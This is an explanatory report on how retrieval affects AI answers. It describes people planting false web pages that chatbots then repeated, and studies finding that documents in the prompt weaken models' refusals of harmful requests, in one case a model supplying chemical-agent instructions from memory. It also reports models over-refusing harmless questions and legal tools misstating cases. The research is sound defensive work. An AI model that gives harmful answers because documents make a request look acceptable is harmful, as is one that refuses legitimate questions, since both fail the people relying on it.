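Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a made-up article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the article referred to a contest in South Dakota. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain reports that ChatGPT repeated the claim to people who asked. Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, did so within a day. Anthropic's Claude did not.

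Google replied that such questions fall into "data voids", where little reliable information exists, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. No model had any stored knowledge of a hot-dog ranking, and no other page contradicted Germain's, so this was not a knowledge conflict. But the only source was Germain's own website, which praised him, and a system could have attributed the claim to that site or declined to answer.

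In a second case, described in Lily Ray's *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), a false claim spread without anyone intending it. Ray, a specialist in search engine optimization (SEO, making websites rank well in search), asked the search assistant Perplexity for news in her field in 2025. It described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened. Both of its citations led to machine-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's own AI search features still described the update as real.

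Ray suspects that one machine-written article invented the update and that automated sites copied it from each other, making the story appear to have many sources. She didn't trace the copying, but it would explain how a false claim gains citations. By the earlier calculation, four such copies deserve no more weight than one, but a system that counts matching pages as independent confirmation would treat them as a consensus.

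In January 2026 she tested this by publishing an article on her personal blog about a Google update she had invented. Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real, including a joke about leftover pizza. ChatGPT also repeated the story but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements, which shows the value of checking a claim against the source best placed to know. She deleted the article after other sites began to circulate it.

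Machine-written pages can also displace better ones in the search results a model receives. In simulations for *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), adversarial content reached 19% exposure in results ranked by BM25, while rankers based on language models resisted it better but needed more computation. Answers could remain accurate while their sources became less varied, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem early. Retrieved pages can also contain hidden instructions to the model, a separate security problem.

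### News audits before and after web search

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, by which time the chatbots had adopted live web search. The last row of the table follows from NewsGuard's combined rate of false and missing answers, which fell from 49% to 35%.

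| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline covers only the first row, but the chatbots also corrected more claims. Of the 31 percentage points that had been non-answers, about 17 became false answers and 14 became correct ones. Under the scoring rule used earlier, the 2025 results are worse if the penalty for a false answer is more than about 0.8 points, and most people would probably set it higher for false news.

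NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, but developers also relaxed the training that made chatbots decline questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 most chatbots were trained to decline most questions about news and politics. Relaxing that training would replace refusals with both true and false answers, even without search. An audit that ran the same models with and without search could separate the two effects.

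The results also differed widely between products. Perplexity went from no false claims to 46%, while Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%, according to Euronews (2025). Axios lists Claude as unchanged and Gemini as rising from 7% to 17%. The overall rate also varied from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported false claims in 20% of answers, and the rate was 35% a month later, so comparing two Augusts gives at best a rough idea of the trend. In June the combined rate of false and missing answers was 40%, which NewsGuard (2025) blamed on fast-moving events in which false claims spread before accurate reporting appeared.

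*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports better results from a newer test. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. The questions and criteria differed from those of the 2025 audit, so the figures don't show how much chatbots improved.

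NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines by that standard. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries missed the falsehood most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. Some did, including one in which Meta's chatbot repeated an invented magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers in France but added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

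The sources available to a chatbot seem to affect its accuracy. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own tests AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and others also found that having fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. These articles give the model parametric knowledge that can counter a false page.

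## Bloomberg's safety tests: refusals when documents are in the prompt

Documents can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study for the financial data company Bloomberg, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) point out that developers design refusal training mainly for questions asked without documents. They tested whether models still refuse when they have documents to answer from. The documents came from Wikipedia, with nothing harmful planted in them.

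### Harmful questions with and without Wikipedia

The researchers took 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety benchmarks. They fall into 16 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy, from malware and fraud to tailored financial advice. Eleven models answered each question in three settings. In the first, they had no documents. In the second, they received five Wikipedia paragraphs, which BM25 had picked from about 20 million, and were told to use only those paragraphs. In the third, they received the paragraphs but could also use their own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

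Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with documents in the prompt. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 unsafe answers to more than 500. Letting the models use their own knowledge made almost no difference, so the table covers only the first two settings. A set of five paragraphs counts as harmful if at least one contains a harmful answer to the question. The overall rates with documents, apart from Llama-3-8B's, are calculated from the last two columns and the share of harmful sets.

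| Unsafe answers | No documents | With documents | With harmless sets | With harmful sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Only three models, Claude, Gemma and Zephyr, changed little overall. Zephyr's developers had removed its safety alignment, so it had little safety behavior for the documents to weaken. Claude's rate of unsafe answers roughly tripled but stayed near one in a hundred, which shows that a model can still refuse when documents are in the prompt.

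### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

The obvious suspect is the documents, since even Wikipedia describes famous malware. But only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, and the other 94.7% did not. For Llama-3-8B, the two groups combine as

$$0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315 \approx 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092 .$$

About 82% of its unsafe answers therefore came from harmless sets. If Bloomberg had removed every harmful paragraph, and the affected questions had then drawn unsafe answers as often as the rest, the rate would have dropped only to 7.9%. Cleaning the collection would still be worthwhile, because a harmful set made an unsafe answer about four times as likely.

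An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from harmless document sets and noticed two patterns. In some, the model repurposed the documents. For example, one paragraph explained why people deny climate change and how to counter them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favor of denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. It would not have given those details if asked the same question without documents.

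Bloomberg's researchers suspect that refusal training doesn't generalize to RAG. During that training, a model learns to decline harmful questions that stand alone. In RAG it has to summarize sources, which may seem like a different, harmless task, and relevant paragraphs may make the topic seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it also draws on its own knowledge to be helpful. The researchers did not look inside the models to test this explanation, but it fits their findings that a single paragraph was enough to change the models' behavior and that adding more made unsafe answers more likely.

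### Why Gemma looked safe

Gemma-7B gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with documents than without. To find out why, the researchers gave each model 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often with a reply that the paragraphs held no relevant information. The other models answered 64–78% correctly and declined less than 5%, so some of Gemma's apparent safety came from failing to find information in the documents.

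However, when the paragraphs contain no harmful answer and the model may use nothing else, the correct reply is that the documents don't contain the answer. A model with no refusal training would therefore look safe on most of Bloomberg's questions if it followed its instructions, but would become unsafe as soon as a search returned a page with the answer. So a test has to distinguish between declining because the request is harmful and declining because the context is insufficient.

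### RAG-Safety-Bench's four conditions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, made this separation. Their benchmark supplies the documents directly, so a weak retriever can't make a model look safe by missing a harmful page. Each of 346 harmful questions appears in four conditions:

- without documents
- with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer
- with articles on the same topic that don't contain it
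- with random harmless articles, for instance on gardening

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each answered 82–92% of harmless questions correctly when given the right document, so poor reading can't explain their refusals, although it did explain Gemma-7B's. The table shows how often each model's answer to a harmful question contained the specific information requested.

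| | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, not harm. An answer can present the expected facts as history and do little damage. Three safety judges rated harm separately, and the harm rates they found were lower but followed a similar pattern.

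For all five models, the judges found the most harm when a document contained the answer, which confirms the less surprising half of the Bloomberg result. Random articles produced the least harm, so a longer input alone doesn't explain the problem. But many of the refusals with random articles were for lack of information, and they would offer no protection if the model were given an article that contained the answer.

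The more surprising claim, that harmless documents can also cause unsafe answers, held clearly only for Qwen. Phi-4 gave unsafe answers slightly more often than it did without documents but remained very safe. The other three models returned to about their no-document rates or fell below them. In one answer about a chemical agent, Qwen first stated that the documents lacked the information, then supplied instructions from memory. With random articles, it stopped after the first statement.

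An and colleagues also concluded that the safest model without documents would probably be the safest with them. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 fit this pattern, ranking first and second both with and without documents. But Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe with either the article that contained the answer or related articles. A developer who chose a model by its refusal scores without documents could therefore pick one that is less safe than the alternatives when documents are added.

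The two studies may have reached different results with harmless documents because they used different kinds of questions. Bloomberg's included requests to write speeches or guides, for which a model can adapt almost any related text. RAG-Safety-Bench excludes requests to generate harmful content. Its questions are about particular facts from Wikipedia articles, many of which a small model doesn't know. If a fact is in neither the documents nor the weights, the model can't reveal it. With 346 questions, the benchmark could also miss an increase of two or three points.

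### Web pages, search and commercial models

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found the effect with real web pages, including pages that warn against the harmful behavior. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers from eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with irrelevant pages, 2.25 with a relevant page that opposed the behavior, and 2.91 with one that directly enabled it. When models answered from warning pages, the harmful details in their answers were often absent from the page, which supports Bloomberg's observation about parametric knowledge.

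Three models appear in both this study and RAG-Safety-Bench, and the results agree. Warning pages raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 0.93 but had no statistically reliable effect on Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly half of Llama's responses in the web-page tests contained only a command to fetch the page, which may have hidden part of an increase. Whether harmless documents weaken refusals seems to depend on the model, presumably because developers train their models differently.

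Warning pages had little effect on some commercial models, raising the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1. They raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 0.22 and the scores of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61.

In the tests above, the researchers chose the document or the search query. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let the model decide whether to search and what to search for. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia and 85–89% with web search, depending on the software that ran the search. On a second set, it refused 75%, 68% and 57–63%, respectively. Instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering usually restored some refusals, but GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on the first set with Wikipedia fell further, from 85% to 76%.

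With a small Llama model, Yu and colleagues found that one retrieved document caused most of the drop, and that more documents or better search queries changed little. An and colleagues, however, saw more harm with more documents. Both studies suggest that retrieving fewer documents won't solve the problem alone.

### What the judges count as unsafe

Almost all these figures depend on automatic judges. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 agreed with another safety judge on 85% of answers. It flagged almost none of Llama-3-8B's responses without documents, which shows that it rarely flags a plain refusal. With documents, Llama-3-8B gave more answers that weren't refusals, and these are harder to judge. Some of the extra 500 flagged answers may be harmless summaries that the judge flagged because of their topic.

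Judges can differ widely. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud and scams as unsafe, while the Allen Institute's WildGuard flagged 16.2%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe only if at least two of their three judges agreed, and all three showed broadly the same trends. Nawal and colleagues had people rescore 400 answers, and the new scores agreed substantially with their judge's. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

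What counts as harm also depends on the product. Bloomberg assumed that a model should refuse the same questions with and without documents. Without documents, Llama-3-8B's three weakest categories included unauthorized legal practice and tailored financial advice. An and colleagues acknowledge that a model might properly answer a legal question from a collection of statutes.

It also matters whether harmful content comes from a retrieved document or from the model's training. If a model repeats a Wikipedia article, the user could have read the article anyway, and the operator can remove it from the collection. Removing harmful articles won't help when an article prompts the model to reveal something else it learned in training. An output filter could catch both kinds of harm, but in tests by Nawal and colleagues, a filter based on Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 21–25%.

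The models Bloomberg tested date from 2024 or earlier, and RAG-Safety-Bench covers only small open models, because sending its questions to commercial services would break their terms. Neither study can show how well the leading models of 2026 refuse harmful requests.

### Refusal training with search included

An and colleagues recommend safety training designed for RAG. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SafeSearch* with models that run their own searches. They first found that such models gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search. Training them only to answer correctly, as Search-R1 does, raised that figure to as much as three times.

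SafeSearch keeps Search-R1's reward for ordinary questions but adds harmful requests to the training. For these requests, a judge gives unsafe answers a negative score and rates safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The model can therefore score higher by explaining the law or suggesting a safe alternative than by refusing without explanation. The model also gets a small reward for each safe search query and a penalty for each unsafe one. Otherwise, it would get no direct signal about which searches led to unsafe answers.

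Zhan and colleagues report that the method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's harmful answers by over 90%, and that the model still answered questions about as well as when trained for accuracy alone. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from training and isn't inherent to retrieval. As in the faithfulness studies, a model judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

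Such training could also make models refuse harmless questions. A nurse who asks how to treat an overdose needs an answer even if one of the retrieved pages contains harmful text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with sets of three to seven passages, many of which included harmful text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased, and most often in chemistry.

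The passages were far more harmful than ordinary search results, so these rates don't predict how often a deployed system would refuse. Some refusals may also have been correct, because the prompt limited the model to passages that didn't always contain the answer. Still, Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that most consistently kept refusing harmful requests when given harmless documents, and this may be partly because it reacts to dangerous text whatever the user asks. SafeSearch's question-answering tests would probably miss mistaken refusals triggered by harmful passages, since trivia questions rarely retrieve any.

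## Legal research tools: errors despite a curated collection

A company that sells RAG to professionals can choose the documents, which rules out invented web pages as a source of error. Legal research is a good test of how much this helps. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated the American market, keep large collections of court decisions and statutes and flag decisions that are no longer good law. Both companies added language models to these collections in 2023. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims and found that the companies' tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

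### What counted as an error

The researchers tested three products. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without any documents.

Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general law, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools fail.

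People with legal expertise then sorted the answers by hand into accurate, incomplete and hallucinated. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right, and incomplete if it cites nothing. It is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, because that source doesn't support the statement. A refusal to answer counts as incomplete, and any false statement, however minor, makes an answer a hallucination.

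This standard is stricter than "supported" as used so far, because the cited source must also be law that applies to the question. An answer that accurately repeats an overruled decision fails. But a partial answer counts as correct if nothing in it is false.

To check the labels, a fourth person independently relabeled 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37%.

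### Results with and without documents

The GPT-4 figure below comes from LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which reports it from the study's chart. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
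| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 57% with incomplete | see left | 43% | at least 43% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Comparing Westlaw's tool with GPT-4 comes closest to isolating the effect of retrieval, because the tool appears to run on GPT-4. The tool's hallucination rate was 10 points lower, but with 202 questions the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. GPT-4's instructions also told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstaining and may have raised its error rate. Retrieval probably helped, but the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much.

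Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool both draw on large collections of American law, yet Lexis+ AI hallucinated about half as often. Some of the gap comes from answer length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI's answers were as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word stayed the same, its figure in the last column would rise from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

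Ask Practical Law AI gave no complete answer to most questions, yet nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, so it was poor at selecting which questions to answer. With a penalty of 3 for each hallucinated answer, it would still score higher than Westlaw's tool (−0.31 against −0.57) because it gave far fewer complete answers. Only Lexis+ AI, at 0.14, would score above zero, which is the score for answering nothing.

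### How the tools went wrong

Some errors began with the search. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Legal search is also hard because the legal issue that decides the answer may not appear in the question. When asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful-death suit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence.

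At other times the tool had a relevant decision but misstated what the court decided. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a bank that receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not recovered "any part" of the property it lost. Westlaw's tool cited the case for the opposite rule.

Westlaw's tool also mistook a party's argument for the court's ruling. Its answer was that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognized a federal sentencing statute as unconstitutional, but the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected it. Judges often set out an argument at length before rejecting it, so a chunk from the middle of an opinion can look like a ruling. This kind of error may therefore come from how a pipeline splits documents, even though it looks like the model misread the text.

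In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and its "undue burden" test for abortion laws, but Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI still gave the test as current law. Lexis+ AI cited another case that described *Casey*. No court had overturned that case, and LexisNexis's own symbol marked it as sound, so checking its status would not have caught the error. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, one of them in its title. Its retriever had found the right material, and the model probably misread it.

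Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it writes the answer first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a warning flag. If so, readers get no citations for the claims that most need checking.

The remaining kind of error was agreeing with a false premise. One question to Ask Practical Law AI falsely implied that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the same-sex marriage decision. The tool didn't correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

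### Search, reading and behavior

The products show which documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare those documents with each hallucinated answer and judge what had probably gone wrong. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of the product's hallucinated answers with that cause, and the second, calculated from the overall rates, is the share of all questions. A hallucinated answer can have several causes.

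| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor retrieval | 47% / 8% | 20% / 7% | 34% / 6% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% / 6% | 23% / 8% | 34% / 6% |
| Reasoning error | 28% / 5% | 61% / 20% | 49% / 8% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 1% |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had retrieval problems on about the same share of questions. Nearly all of the difference between them came from reasoning errors, such as misread holdings and misattributed arguments. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, whose main weakness was in how it used the documents it retrieved. These causes are informed guesses, because the products don't show which passages of a document the model received.

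A legal research tool can cite a source that doesn't apply because the search failed or because the model misread what the search returned. When asked about certain bankruptcy deadlines, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. The retrieved excerpt may have omitted the detail that showed the case didn't apply, or the model may have ignored that detail.

Of the causes of error, agreement with a false premise is the one preference training can most clearly change, since labelers can reward answers that correct the user. It was also the least common cause. The tools gave their highest share of accurate answers on false-premise questions, partly because the scoring accepted replies that no relevant source could be found. Training could also reduce misreading, as the faithfulness rewards described earlier did on a smaller scale. When the search misses a document, training can at best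 make the model abstain.

### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. LexisNexis promoted the results in a press release, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. Emily Colbert, who manages the Practical Law products, objected in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had not built Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes. It had designed the tool to decline questions that its guides didn't cover, including many in the study.

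Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the team had asked three times for access to Westlaw's tool without success, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Colbert wrote that Thomson Reuters provided access in the days before publication, but the revised preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), puts it after the first results appeared.

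Colbert's objection accounts for many of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers, which were arguably appropriate for a product with a limited collection. It doesn't account for the hallucinated ones, since a tool designed to decline questions outside its collection should have declined those too. When the researchers ran the same questions on the product Thomson Reuters recommended, it gave more accurate answers but hallucinated about twice as often.

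Thomson Reuters then reported that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). The company used hundreds of real legal research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

The gap between the company's figure and Stanford's 42% comes partly from different definitions. Another 25% of the Stanford answers were incomplete, so 67% avoided both false statements and misleading citations. The questions may explain much of the remaining gap, since Magesh and colleagues made theirs deliberately challenging and don't claim that their rates apply to everyday use. Both figures could be right for their own questions, but outsiders can't check the company's figure without its questions and grading rules.

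When LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test, it promised that linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that answers would be perfect. Magesh and colleagues point out that if this only means the cited cases must exist, a tool could meet the standard by linking to the same famous case in every answer. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the claim.

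### Vals AI's 2025 evaluation

The Stanford results cover products from spring 2024. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested newer products on 200 questions from law firms. Its report, *VLAIR* (2025), compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source.

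The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers scored lower partly because their shorter answers left out points in the reference answer. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had web search, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of retrieval. It suggests that a specialized legal collection helped more with finding good authorities than with reaching the right answer.

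These scores can't be set beside Stanford's to measure progress, because Vals AI gives partial credit where Stanford gives none:

| Answer | Stanford | Vals AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right conclusion with a minor factual error | Hallucinated | 2 of 3 points for accuracy |
| Correct, but cites law that has since changed | Hallucinated | 2 of 3 points for sources |
| Correct, with some citations that don't support it | Hallucinated | 1 of 3 points for sources |

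An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of answers were free of errors. The questions also differed, because Vals AI included a hint about where to look, such as "Search federal case law", which removes part of the retrieval problem. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these.

The choice of products limits the comparison further. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. The published results could therefore overstate how well the market as a whole performs. They include neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

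Some of the errors still resemble those from 2024. One question concerned a buyer's rights when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognized it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they treated it as a real estate question, failed to find the right provisions, or both. As in the plane-crash question, the tools had to identify the legal issue before searching for the right law.

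On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right documents, but sometimes answered anyway from its own knowledge. The graders gave some of these answers partial credit.

Repeating the Stanford test on current LexisNexis and Westlaw products would show whether they have improved. The researchers would need new questions of the same kinds, because the companies have had access to the old ones since 2024 and could have fixed the errors on those questions without fixing their causes.

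## Google's AI Overviews: correct answers that their sources do not support

In 2024, Google began placing generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results, and it reports that more than 2 billion people see them. Many of these people never open a link, whereas lawyers are trained to read the cases a research tool cites. Three audits in 2026 compared overviews with the pages they cite and found that 11% to 53% of the claims checked lacked support. Much of that range comes from differences in what the audits counted as a claim and as evidence.

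According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), AI Overviews use a custom version of Google's Gemini model alongside the search ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The model writes a summary from retrieved web pages and links to them, which makes AI Overviews a form of RAG. Google claims that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" because they draw on search results.

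Google is more likely to show an overview when a search is phrased as a question. In tests by Xu and colleagues, overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. For searches beginning with "how", the rate was 84.3%. They cite a field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so for many people the summary replaces the pages.

### Oumi's test for The New York Times

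In 2025 The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that builds tools for detecting hallucinations, to check AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions described earlier. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the Times article, reports that 85% of the answers were accurate in October, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. But it also reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

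Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that the figures on support come from far fewer questions. Oumi judged support only when every link in an overview led to a specific passage it could retrieve. That left 1,609 questions for Gemini 3, and only 158 with usable overviews from both models.

| | Gemini 2, 158 questions | Gemini 3, same 158 | Gemini 3, 1,609 questions |
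| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% | 9% |

The 37% and 56% are therefore shares of all 158 answers, not just the correct ones. Among correct answers, the shares are 42% and 60%, and 57% in the larger set. By a rough calculation, the 19-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The rise is probably real for these questions, but 158 questions chosen by how easily Oumi could read the links are weak evidence about the whole product.

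The table can also mislead because Oumi marked an overview correct if it answered the question, but checked every claim in it for support. Suppose an overview gives the right year for a museum's opening, links to a page with that year, and adds a claim about the architect that no linked page supports. Oumi would count it as correct with an unsupported claim, although a reader could quickly verify the answer. The results don't show how often the answer itself lacked support.

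Two of the article's examples show different kinds of error. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction. Better sources could have prevented the first error, but in the second case Google had already found the right page.

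### Objections to the test

Google objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. According to Webb, readers who commented on the Times article questioned how one AI could reliably grade another.

The errors in SimpleQA matter less than Google suggests. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions, but Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three points. Oumi also checked support against the linked passages, so a mistake in SimpleQA's answer key can't cause a claim to count as unsupported.

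The complaint about an AI judge is stronger. Oumi used GPT-5 to grade correctness and HallOumi++, its own unreleased model, to grade support. It also sells this kind of tool. Oumi checked the support judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found very few errors, which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to settle the matter.

Google is right that SimpleQA's questions are unusual, and this undermines the most quoted statistic from the test. TechSpot reports that users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. That number assumes that one in ten of Google's 5 trillion searches a year returns a false overview, but many searches return no overview at all. If 13.7% of searches returned one, the overall rate Xu and colleagues measured for trending searches, the total would be about 8 million an hour. It would be lower still if everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA's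 questions.

The Times also cites Google's own test of Gemini 3, in which the model gave wrong information 28% of the time without search. This is close to the result in the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, where Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of SimpleQA right. If the questions and models were similar enough to compare, search cut the errors from 28% to 9%. So retrieval seems to have made the answers much more accurate, even though the linked pages often did not fully support them.

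### 98,020 claims from trending searches

Xu and colleagues avoided artificial questions by using searches that were trending in the United States. They collected these from 19 Google Trends categories every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and ran them in a fresh browser. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. About half the searches concerned sports.

They then used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into separate claims, 13 on average, and to compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. The model gave each claim one of five labels:

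| Label | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. A cited page states this directly. |
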